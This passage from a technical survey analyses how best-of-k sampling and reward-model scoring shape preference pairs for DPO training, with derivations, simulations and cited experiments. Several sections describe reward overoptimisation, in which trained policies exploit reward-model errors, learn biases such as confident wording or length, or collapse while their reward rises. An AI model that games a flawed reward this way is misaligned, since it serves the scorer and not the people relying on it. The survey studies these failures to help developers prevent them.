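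$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_k(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{constant} = (k-1)\log F + \text{constant}$$

The logarithm increases with F, so the learned reward ranks responses in the true order even though the reward model is never given the true scores. But it preserves only the order of the scores, not the sizes of the gaps between them. If the scorer puts two responses ten points apart and the sampling model almost never generates a response that scores between them, the learned margin is close to zero.

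If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of k samples, the same steps give a learned reward of (k − 1) log(F/(1 − F)). For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, each extra sample then widens the margin by log(0.9/0.5) + log(0.5/0.1), or 2.20. With a random rejected response, only the first term remains, and the margin grows by 0.59 per sample. Other pairs of responses show a further difference:

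| Percentiles of the two responses | Growth per sample, random rejected | Growth per sample, worst-of-k rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50th and 10th | 1.61 | 2.20 |
| 90th and 50th | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 99th and 90th | 0.10 | 2.40 |

With random rejected responses, the learned reward separates poor answers from average ones but hardly distinguishes good answers from excellent ones. At k = 8, the margin between the 99th and 90th percentiles is only 0.7, compared with 16.8 when the rejected responses are worst-of-k.

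### When both responses come from the same set

Best-vs-random and best-vs-worst take both responses from the same k samples, so with a perfect scorer the chosen response is always better. Pukdee and colleagues show that no formula like the one above exists in this case. An independent sample beats the best of k with probability 1/(k + 1), so the independent version includes some pairs in the wrong order, which keep the margins finite. Without such pairs, once a reward model orders every pair correctly, doubling all its scores reduces the loss further. The scores stop growing only when training ends or something in the model limits them.

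The same argument applies to DPO. If every pair is correctly ordered and the policy is flexible enough, DPO has no finite optimum for the implicit reward gap at any β. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of updates.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for reward models with bounded scores, best-vs-random approaches its independent counterpart as k grows. The average squared difference between their margins is at most a constant divided by k − 1. This makes sense because the share of wrongly ordered pairs in the independent dataset falls from a third at k = 2 to 6% at k = 16.

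For best-vs-worst, the bound is a constant times ρ^k, where ρ is less than 1. The proof relies on the k samples eventually including the single best and the single worst response the model can write. If each has a probability of one in a million, ρ^400 is still 0.9996. The bound therefore gives little information about how quickly best-vs-worst converges for a language model, even though its exponential form suggests much faster convergence.

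### What large k leaves out

The wider margins come at a cost, because large k produces few comparisons between ordinary responses. For any continuous distribution of scores, the share of pairs in which both responses fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles is:

| k | Best-vs-random | Best-vs-worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 51% | 33% |
| 16 | 16% | 3% |

Pukdee and colleagues represent the dataset as a network in which each comparison links two responses. When rejected responses are chosen at random, the network turns into a star as k grows, with the best response at the centre. When the worst of k responses is rejected instead, the network shrinks towards a single link between the best response and the worst.

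The paper proves a lower bound on connectivity that falls exponentially with k. Its upper bound includes a term that doesn't change with k when the rejected response is chosen at random, and never falls below a fixed constant when the rejected response is the worst of k. The theorems therefore allow connectivity to shrink exponentially but don't prove that it does. In the paper's experiments, measured connectivity fell as k increased.

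Their bound on accuracy combines the two effects. The part due to estimation error is proportional to

$$\frac{C(n)}{k^2\,\lambda}$$

where λ is connectivity and C(n) decreases as the number of pairs, n, increases. Doubling k reduces this error if connectivity falls by less than a factor of four, and increases it if connectivity falls by more. When n is large, the error is already small and wider margins have less to offer.

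### Choosing k for a budget

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the trade-off on artificial data with 16 possible responses, using independent rejected responses and averaging over 20 runs. With few pairs, larger k gave more accurate reward models. From 8,192 pairs onwards, k = 2 matched or beat every larger value, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10% ahead of k = 8. Having only 16 responses makes the loss of variety unusually severe. The best response is chosen in 12% of draws at k = 2 and 40% at k = 8, whereas a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice.

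The next experiment used UltraFeedback prompts with responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 were treated as the truth. The learned reward model was a single linear layer on top of a frozen copy of Llama.

Larger k again helped when there were few pairs. With 2,048 pairs at k = 16, the model reached the same accuracy as with 8,192 pairs at k = 2, but this required generating 32,768 responses, twice the 16,384 needed at k = 2. Best-vs-worst did better than best-vs-random when there were few pairs and about as well when there were many. Responses from three other models gave broadly similar results.

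On the artificial data, k = 2 overtook larger values of k, but here it never did. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs don't cover all possible comparisons evenly. Xiao and colleagues reported that scores under best-vs-worst fell at large k. Low connectivity might help explain that result, but scores did not fall this way in this experiment.

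Based on these results, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large k when preference labels are scarce, and a small k with more pairs when labels are easy to get and generation is the main constraint. The first recommendation depends on what counts as a label. Finding the best of k responses by tournament takes k − 1 comparisons, not about log₂ k as they state, which is the number of rounds. A tournament among 16 responses has four rounds and 15 comparisons, so labelling 2,048 pairs at k = 16 would take 30,720 human comparisons, almost four times as many as 8,192 pairs at k = 2. A large k saves human effort only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they might with images.

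Developers who score responses with a reward model are in the second situation, where the advice favours small k. Xiao and colleagues found a 13-point gain when they increased k from two to five, but this does not necessarily contradict the advice. They kept the prompts fixed, so five samples used 2.5 times as much generation, and they did not test whether two samples on 2.5 times as many prompts would have done as well. They also measured the trained policy, while Pukdee and colleagues measured only the accuracy of a reward model and left the effect on policies as an open question.

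### Changing the distribution of responses

Developers can also widen particular margins by changing which responses they sample. Pukdee and colleagues call the share of responses that score between two others the *between mass*, and recommend increasing it for the comparisons that matter most. Increasing it widens the margin if one of the two quantiles stays fixed, but the pair's position also matters. With random rejected responses, the margin between the 50th and 10th percentiles grows almost three times as fast as the margin between the 90th and 50th, although both pairs have the same between mass.

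To test the recommendation, they resampled responses to add or remove weight in a band of scores 30 percentile points wide. They built 512 best-vs-random pairs at k = 4 for each version and averaged the accuracy over ten runs:

| Task | What improved accuracy | What reduced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses, or fewer low-scoring ones |
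| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Fewer middle-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
| General prompts (UltraFeedback) | Fewer middle- to high-scoring responses | More middle- to high-scoring responses |

For safety, they argue that extra mediocre answers widen the margin between harmful and acceptable answers because they fall between the two. For general prompts, the aim was to spread responses over a broad range of quality, but giving more weight to one part of that range concentrates them there.

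The mathematics result is harder to predict from the recommendation, which calls for many almost-correct solutions. The original responses scored around 25, about the same as the correct answers in the test set, while the incorrect ones averaged around 15. A developer would need these scores to see why removing the middle band could help. The scorer also made errors on this task, often scoring incorrect solutions higher than correct ones. Pukdee and colleagues therefore kept only test pairs in which the correct solution scored at least two points higher, so the result may not apply to problems that the scorer gets wrong.

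### The best-of-k distribution as a target for DPO

Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy also shows what DPO would aim for with best-of-k pairs. The following is a derivation, not an experimental result. With chosen responses from π_k and independent random rejected responses from π_ref, the formula gives

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_k(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,F^{(k-1)/\beta}$$

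The result has the same form as a best-of-m distribution with

$$m = 1 + \frac{k-1}{\beta}$$

At β = 1, DPO's target is the best-of-k distribution, which supplied the chosen responses. At β = 0.1, the target overshoots that distribution, so pairs built from five samples give a best-of-41 target and pairs built from eight give a best-of-71 target.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows how far the best-of-k distribution is from the reference model. The best of k responses beats a single sample from the reference model with probability k/(k + 1), and the KL divergence of the best-of-k distribution from the reference model is log k − (k − 1)/k. The best-of-5 distribution therefore wins 83% of comparisons at a divergence of 0.81, while the best-of-41 distribution wins 98% at a divergence of 2.74, which is more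 than three times as large.

When each rejected response is the worst of a separate set of k, the corresponding weight is (F/(1 − F))^((k−1)/β). At the usual values of β, this weight grows so fast near F = 1 that the target distribution puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response the model can write. Training on a limited number of pairs would stop well before reaching this target.

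Gui and colleagues prove that no policy with the same divergence can beat the best-of-k win rate by as much as one percentage point. They therefore aim to train a model to match the best-of-k distribution, so that one sample from it is as good as the best of k. Their method, BoNBoN, uses best-vs-worst pairs but replaces the DPO loss with an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best response and a squared-error loss based on IPO, a relative of DPO. The squared-error loss penalises the policy for separating a pair too much as well as too little.

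The squared-error term needs a target for the difference in log(π/π_ref) between the best and worst responses. Under the best-of-k distribution, this log-ratio is (k − 1) log F plus a constant, and averaging the difference over best-vs-worst pairs gives

$$(k-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

For k = 8, the target is 18.1. Once a pair reaches it, the squared-error term stops widening the gap. At that point, DPO with β = 0.1 would have an implicit gap of 1.8 and still give the pair a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.5 at the start, so it would keep widening the gap. BoNBoN matches the best-of-k distribution only approximately, because 18.1 is an average and the true difference varies from pair to pair.

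Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation tasks with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They compared it with DPO and IPO at several values of β, using the same pairs of best and worst responses from eight samples. BoNBoN had higher win rates for a given amount of change in the model. DPO and IPO reached similar win rates only with settings that changed the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. Fine-tuning on the best responses alone barely improved on the reference model.

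DPO's longer responses are consistent with overshooting, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause because BoNBoN also includes the fine-tuning term, which stops the policy from lowering the probability of both responses. When Gui and colleagues used the squared-error term alone, the model tended to write very long responses even though the target was finite. They also used the same reward model to select the pairs and measure the win rates, so learning that model's errors could not lower any method's win rate.

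## How errors in the reward model enter the selected pairs

Pukdee and colleagues' results assume a scorer that makes no mistakes, but real reward models make many. The ranker in the RSO experiments disagreed with human labels on 27% of held-out TL;DR comparisons. Errors like these can enter the pairs as wrong labels, inflated gaps or a consistent bias towards some feature of the text. A simple model shows how much of each to expect.

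### Half of the gap is error

Suppose the reward for a response is its true quality plus an error, r = q + e. Both parts are normally distributed with the same variance, and the errors are independent of quality and of each other. This reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly:

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}} = \frac12+\frac14 = 0.75$$

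The reward gap g is the true gap Δq plus the difference in errors Δe. These two parts have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any observed gap. If s is the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt, the true gap given g is normal with mean g/2 and variance s²/2. The label is wrong when the true gap is negative, which has probability

$$P(\text{wrong label}\mid g) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)$$

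where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula also holds for pairs selected from k responses. Best-vs-worst uses only the scores, and once we know a response's own score, the other scores carry no further information about its error.

At the average best-vs-worst gap for each k, with gaps in standard deviations of the score, this gives:

| Responses sampled (k) | Reward gap | Expected true gap | Wrong labels |
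|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 21% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 1.16 | 5% |
| 8 | 2.85 | 1.42 | 2% |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1.77 | 0.6% |

Gaps vary around these averages, and narrow gaps add more wrong labels than wide ones remove. Averaged over all prompts, the share of wrong labels is 25% for k = 2 (the same as for random pairs), about 8% for k = 5 and a little over 1% for k = 16.

Selecting extreme scores therefore makes the labels more reliable but overstates the reward gap more. As k increases from 5 to 16, wrong labels at the average gap fall by a factor of eight, while the expected overstatement grows from 1.16 to 1.77 standard deviations. This overstatement affects thresholds on the gap and losses that include it, but doesn't directly affect plain DPO.

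The eight example scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6. The best-vs-worst gap of 5.3 then corresponds to an expected true gap of 2.65 and a 1% chance of a wrong label. The top two responses, whose scores differ by 0.8, would be in the wrong order 36% of the time. A pair that just passes RS-DPO's threshold of 1.73 would have a 22% chance of a wrong label.

Error also reduces the average gap in true quality that a given number of samples produces. With five samples, a perfect scorer would produce an average gap of 2.33 standard deviations of true quality. This reward model produces 1.64 and would need twelve or thirteen samples to reach 2.33.

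*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors. The expected true quality is the observed score's distance from the average, multiplied by Var(q)/(Var(q) + Var(e)), where q is the true quality and e is the error. The paper calls the resulting shortfall *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people optimise for it.

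A filter can add bias even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a candidate that is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. If developers accept it only when it measures as better, the measurement of an accepted candidate is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

### When a few errors are very large

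With normally distributed errors, more samples always help, but this changes if the reward model occasionally makes a huge error. Suppose it overrates 1% of responses by so much that they always outscore the rest. At k = 5, about 5% of prompts have an overrated response as the chosen one. At k = 16 it is 15%, and at k = 200 it is 87%. The label on these pairs may still be right, because an ordinary response usually beats a poor one, but the chosen response is no better than average. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-k selection, which can find a rare flaw in the scorer only if the model produces responses that trigger it often enough for one to appear among the k draws.

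In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two general results about the expected quality of responses that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises. If the errors are light-tailed, like normal errors, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising. If the errors have a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, expected quality falls back to the average for all responses, because a very high score then almost always comes from a very large error. Both results assume that error and quality are independent.

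To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't measure them directly. They were also skewed left, so unusually low scores lay further from the average than unusually high ones. Best-vs-worst selection takes its rejected responses from that longer tail. Kwa and colleagues add that the independence assumption doesn't seem to hold in practice.

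Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examine the top of the ranking more closely. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at quantile u of the reward model's scores for a prompt. The expected quality of the best-scored of k responses is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,k\,u^{k-1}\,du$$

At k = 64, about half of the weight in this average lies above the 99th percentile. The formula for the lowest-scored response replaces u with 1 − u in the weight, so about half of its weight lies below the 1st percentile. A reward model can therefore be accurate on most pairs and still be unreliable for the responses that best-vs-worst selects.

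If response quality is bounded and independent of the reward model's errors, the quality of the best-of-k response approaches the maximum as k grows when the errors are normal. It levels off when the errors have exponential tails, and eventually returns to the average when the tails are heavier. Even normal errors can make best-of-k worse than a random pick if they vary most on poor responses, because poor responses then tend to get the highest scores. In one simulation of this failure, the reward model still ordered about 83% of pairs correctly.

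Failures on real tasks were rare. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt and checkable answers, and found failures at the top of the ranking only in code generation. They also sampled 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks. None of four reward models showed a clear decline in selection accuracy as k grew when the input included the question. When they removed the question, one reward model's selection accuracy on the harder benchmark peaked at k = 4 and fell six percentage points by k = 256.

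These results offer little support for the idea that heavy-tailed error explains the decline that Xiao and colleagues reported at large k. But they concern correctness rather than chat quality, and they cover only the chosen response.

### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

An error shared equally by every response to a prompt cancels in the reward gap and has no effect on the pairs. The 75% accuracy in the example above therefore has to be measured by comparing responses to the same prompt. Comparing raw scores with human ratings across prompts would also count these harmless errors.

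Accuracy within prompts can conflict with accuracy across prompts. In experiments with HelpSteer ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the reward model with the highest accuracy within prompts selected a worse set of responses across prompts than one trained to match each prompt's average rating. Accuracy within prompts is the kind that matters for building pairs.

Error tied to a feature of the response is more harmful. Suppose half of the error variance in the example comes from a fondness for confident wording, which has no relation to quality. The wrong-label rates don't change, but the chosen response increasingly differs from the rejected one in confidence. At the average best-vs-worst gaps:

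| k | Wrong labels | Extra confidence of the chosen response, in standard deviations | Pairs in which the chosen response is more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 0.56 | 68% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.16 | 83% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 1.77 | 93% |

A confident tone accounts for a quarter of the reward gap at every k, so a stricter threshold doesn't reduce its share. With a stricter threshold, a developer who checks only whether people agree with the labels would see the data improve, even though the pairs teach the policy more consistently to sound confident. Response length is the best-known feature of this kind.

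Independent errors partly cancel because they push the policy in different directions on different pairs, but a bias towards one feature doesn't cancel because it pushes in the same direction on every pair. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) provides evidence that preference training can tolerate random errors, although it trained reward models rather than policies. With half of the training labels replaced at random, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%.

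### Experiments with a proxy and a gold reward

Researchers often use a gold reward model in place of true quality, as Xiong and colleagues did in their test of RSO. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. Each proxy then picked the best of k responses from a GPT-3 model, and the gold model scored that response.

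The gold score first rose with k and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. Measured from the average for unselected responses, the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{o}}\, d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log k - \frac{k-1}{k}}$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the best-of-k distribution and the policy, and α and β_o depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β_o). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for k up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for k up to 60,000.

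Independent normal errors in the proxy could not have caused the fall in true quality, because with such errors true quality would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the proxy becoming less accurate on responses unlike its training data. Larger proxies and more training data both improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

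Pair builders use much smaller values of k than this experiment tested. Five samples give d = 0.90 and 400 samples give 2.23, compared with 3.16 for 60,000 samples. But DPO can move the policy past the distribution that supplied the chosen responses. For pairs built from five samples at β = 0.1, the best-of-41 target derived earlier has d = 1.65, compared with 0.90 for the chosen responses.

A more recent test also suggests that training exposes errors that selection doesn't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used a 13-billion-parameter gold model to compare several proxy reward models on 500 held-out prompts. Three of the proxies performed similarly in best-of-k selection, but two of the three policies trained against them with PPO soon got worse.

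Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can overoptimise even though it doesn't query a reward model during training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human-labelled TL;DR pairs, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses at seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

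With all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. At low β, many runs peaked after a quarter of the data. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two losses, and the smallest model was affected most. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal the decline, and for DPO and SLiC the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward had almost no correlation with its win rate.

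*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that overfitting in DPO is a different problem from over-optimization in reinforcement learning, because DPO doesn't search for new responses that exploit the reward model's errors. The distinction is less clear when a reward model is used to build the pairs. Selecting responses with extreme scores from k samples is already a limited search, and DPO can then overfit to the selected responses.

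*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compared best-vs-worst pairs with random pairs, using six responses scored by ArmoRM, and in several cases DPO did better on the random pairs. If wrong labels were the main problem, best-vs-worst pairs should do clearly better, because with six samples the error model predicts about 4% wrong labels at the average best-vs-worst gap, compared with 25% for random pairs. So either ArmoRM makes fewer errors on ordinary pairs than the example assumes, or other effects of selecting extremes outweigh the cleaner labels.

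The choice of scorer can matter a great deal. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO under eight different sources of preference labels, and measured the average of three win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval:

| Source of preferences | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Prompted judge model | 37.7% |
| UltraFeedback labels | 41.7% |
| ArmoRM | 42.2% |
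| RLCF | 42.6% |
| The paper's own 4-billion-parameter model | 46.9% |
| Skywork reward model | 47.1% |
| RubricRM | 47.1% |
| The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model | 48.8% |

A scorer that the paper introduces has the top result, but its lead of 1.7 points is small. The eleven-point range is much harder to attribute to chance.

### What reward-model tests measure

In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores a verified good response above a bad one. They built it partly because earlier test sets reused human preferences on which annotators disagreed, and this capped measurable accuracy at 60% to 70%. ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench with a score of 89.0.

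Choosing between two responses is easier than finding the best of several. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), four existing reward models ordered 67% to 74% of pairs correctly on a video benchmark but picked the best response only 37% to 49% of the time. Missing the best response is less serious for best-vs-worst selection than these figures suggest, because a pair of the second-best and second-worst responses still has the right label.

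*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. It is harder than the original RewardBench because most prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The best model, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking whether responses followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

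In one of the six areas, Malik and colleagues test the reward gap itself, using requests with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". They check whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers. A reward model that fails the second check could score "red" far above "green", and best-vs-worst selection might then train the policy on an arbitrary preference.

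These scores predicted best-of-k results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from 16 responses per prompt on seven benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the test score and average performance. PPO results were much harder to predict. In a test of 17 reward models, those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies if they matched the training setup. Reward models built on a different line of models from the policy often failed to improve it, even with top scores.

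Several later studies also found weak links to training results:

- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. An existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in their performance, and a new benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared rankings of reward models on its own test with the results of using them. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-k and 0.37 for PPO, while two older tests of personal preferences did worse.
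- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two judge models that had similar benchmark scores. One policy kept improving, and the other collapsed even as its reward rose.

One explanation is that ordinary accuracy counts every misordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors are harmless or even helpful to policy-gradient training, which includes PPO. Weighting errors by their harm usually made the accuracy measure correlate better with the trained model's performance, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

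Building pairs has more in common with best-of-k than with PPO, because the reward model only scores responses that the policy has already written. Malik and colleagues' correlation of 0.87 is therefore encouraging, but they did not test DPO on reward-labelled pairs. Tests with one correct response also don't measure whether the lowest-scored response is the worst. The responses in *RewardBench 2* come from 20 models, which may make them easier to tell apart than several samples from one policy.

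A developer can also check whether the reward model ranks responses in the same order when the prompt is paraphrased. *RMGAP* (2026) measures this with sets of four responses. If paraphrasing the prompt reverses the order of two responses, the label on that pair is unreliable, however large the reward gap is.

### Combining several scorers

Averaging several reward models reduces errors that differ between them. In the example, averaging five equally good models with independent errors would raise accuracy on random pairs from 75% to 87%. If half of the error variance were shared by all five, accuracy would reach only 79%, and adding more models could not raise it much above 80%. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors, including biases towards particular features.

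*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a gold model to test ensembles of reward models on up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts. An ensemble almost always beat a single reward model. When 25% of the reward models' training labels were wrong, selecting by the ensemble's average score still led to overoptimisation, but selecting by its lowest score, or by an average reduced where the members disagreed, did not.

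Pessimistic scoring needs a change before developers use it to build preference pairs. It gives each response the lowest score from any reward model, so responses the models disagree about tend to rank lower, and best-vs-worst selection may reject one only because of that disagreement. It is safer to compute a pair's reward gap separately for each model, on a common scale, and use the smallest gap.

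Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three models with a single model with three output layers, and reported similar gold scores after PPO. But three outputs computed from the same internal features are likely to share more errors than separate models. Ensembles reduce exploitation of the reward model's errors but don't eliminate it (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026).

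Developers can also keep a pair only if a second scorer agrees with its label. For random pairs in the example, two equally good scorers with independent errors agree 67% of the time, and requiring agreement cuts the wrong-label rate from 25% to 12.5%. The rate doesn't fall further because both scorers tend to mislabel the same pairs, those with small true gaps. For image generation, *BalancedDPO* (2025) instead takes a majority vote of several reward models, so their scores don't have to be on a common scale.

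*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) used an agreement filter to build a test set for judging the work of AI agents. A panel of judge models scored each attempt, a separate judge then compared the two attempts directly, and the test set included only pairs where the comparison matched the scores. Two human annotators who reviewed a sample agreed with each other well beyond chance, with kappa between 0.71 and 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement shows that they found the differences clear, but it doesn't by itself show that the labels were right.

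Developers can sometimes replace the reward model with a check on the answer. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked three types of scorer by resistance to exploitation. Programs that verify the answer did best, followed by judge models that are given the correct answer. Judge models that compare a response with the best of several earlier responses did worst.

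### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Wrong labels lower the implicit gap that minimises the DPO loss. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that if the training labels favour a response with probability p, the loss is lowest at an implicit gap of log(p/(1 − p)). If judges prefer a response 95% of the time, the best gap is 2.9 with clean labels. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers p to 86% and the best gap to 1.8.

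*Robust DPO* corrects for this. If a share ε of labels is wrong, the corrected loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The second term is the loss with the labels swapped. Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. In the gradient for a single pair, the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.056 at ε = 0.05, to DPO's usual weight of σ(−implicit gap). The weight therefore doesn't approach zero as the gap grows, and if a pair always has the same label, training on the corrected loss widens its implicit gap without limit.

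The assumption that labels flip at random with a fixed probability ε is a poor fit for pairs labelled by a reward model, which gives the same two responses the same label every time. Random flips could cancel out if a pair were labelled repeatedly, but the reward model would repeat its error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that most robust methods also assume uniform error rates, while real disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. The error rate also varies with the reward gap. In the eight-response example, the chance of a wrong label ranges from 1% for the widest gap to 36% for a gap of 0.8. A developer could use the error model to set ε separately for each pair, but would first need human labels to estimate the reward model's error variance.

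Experiments mostly test randomly flipped labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which tries to correct wrong labels during training, tests its method by swapping up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs at random. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B model to write reward functions for assigning health workers. Ordinary DPO did best without added noise, and the robust method overtook it as the noise increased. For best-vs-worst pairs with few wrong labels, a robust loss may therefore perform worse than ordinary DPO. It also can't correct a reward model's bias towards a feature, because the resulting labels are consistent and look like a real preference.

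### When the policy moves away from the reward model

A reward model learns from responses written by an earlier model. As training changes the policy, its responses look less like that data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the SFT model's responses can fit the updated policy's responses poorly. Retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on responses that the current policy is likely to write, improved results on summarisation and dialogue without new labels. Reweighting can't help with responses that the old data doesn't contain.

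DPO on a fixed set of pairs avoids part of this problem because the reward model scores only the initial responses. The problem returns when developers sample new pairs from the updated policy in each round. Even so, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that repeated rounds of DPO consistently beat a single round on fixed data. It also found that a separate preference model labelled the new responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, so using the policy to score its own responses would add errors.

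Collecting new comparisons between rounds addresses the problem more directly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. A new proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters was trained on these labels, and PPO then trained the policy against the proxy. Most configurations had eight runs with different random seeds.

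The proxies became more robust from round to round and the gold scores rose, but most methods gained less after the third round. Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration. Restarting the policy from the SFT model in each round was the most reliable choice, since policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

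Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts that if a policy covers a total distance d in m rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score will be higher than with a single round by an amount proportional to d log m. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The improvement comes entirely from reducing errors on unfamiliar responses. New reward models with the same amount of random error would still overstate the reward gap by as much as before.

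*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes how errors can persist despite retraining. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. New data corrects the scores for those responses, but by then the policy has moved on to others that the reward model has not learned to score. The paper's method estimates these errors from changes in the reward model's scores between updates, and penalises responses that the reward model appears to overrate. Developers could use the same signal when building preference pairs, by rescoring old responses after each update and dropping pairs whose order has changed.

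## Large gaps or small gaps: filters that disagree

Developers can also rank the finished pairs and train on only some of them. They can rank by the reward gap, which comes from a separate reward model, or by the implicit gap, which comes from a language model's own log-probabilities. Three studies from 2025 recommend filters that seem to conflict. One keeps pairs with large gaps, another keeps pairs with small gaps, and the third keeps pairs whose reward gap most exceeds their implicit gap.

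### Keeping pairs with two large gaps

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) favors large gaps because labels are noisy. Suppose the true gap is 2, but an error adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability before a judge decides. The better response then wins 98% of the time when the error is added and 50% when it is subtracted. The average is 74%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.05. A model that fits these labels learns about half of the true gap, an effect Deng and colleagues call parameter shrinkage.

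Choosing pairs with large observed gaps favours pairs whose errors happened to support the label. This inflates the learned gap and counteracts the shrinkage, but the two distortions may not cancel. Deng and colleagues warn that the inflation has no natural limit when the model can fit every label, so training needs regularisation or early stopping.

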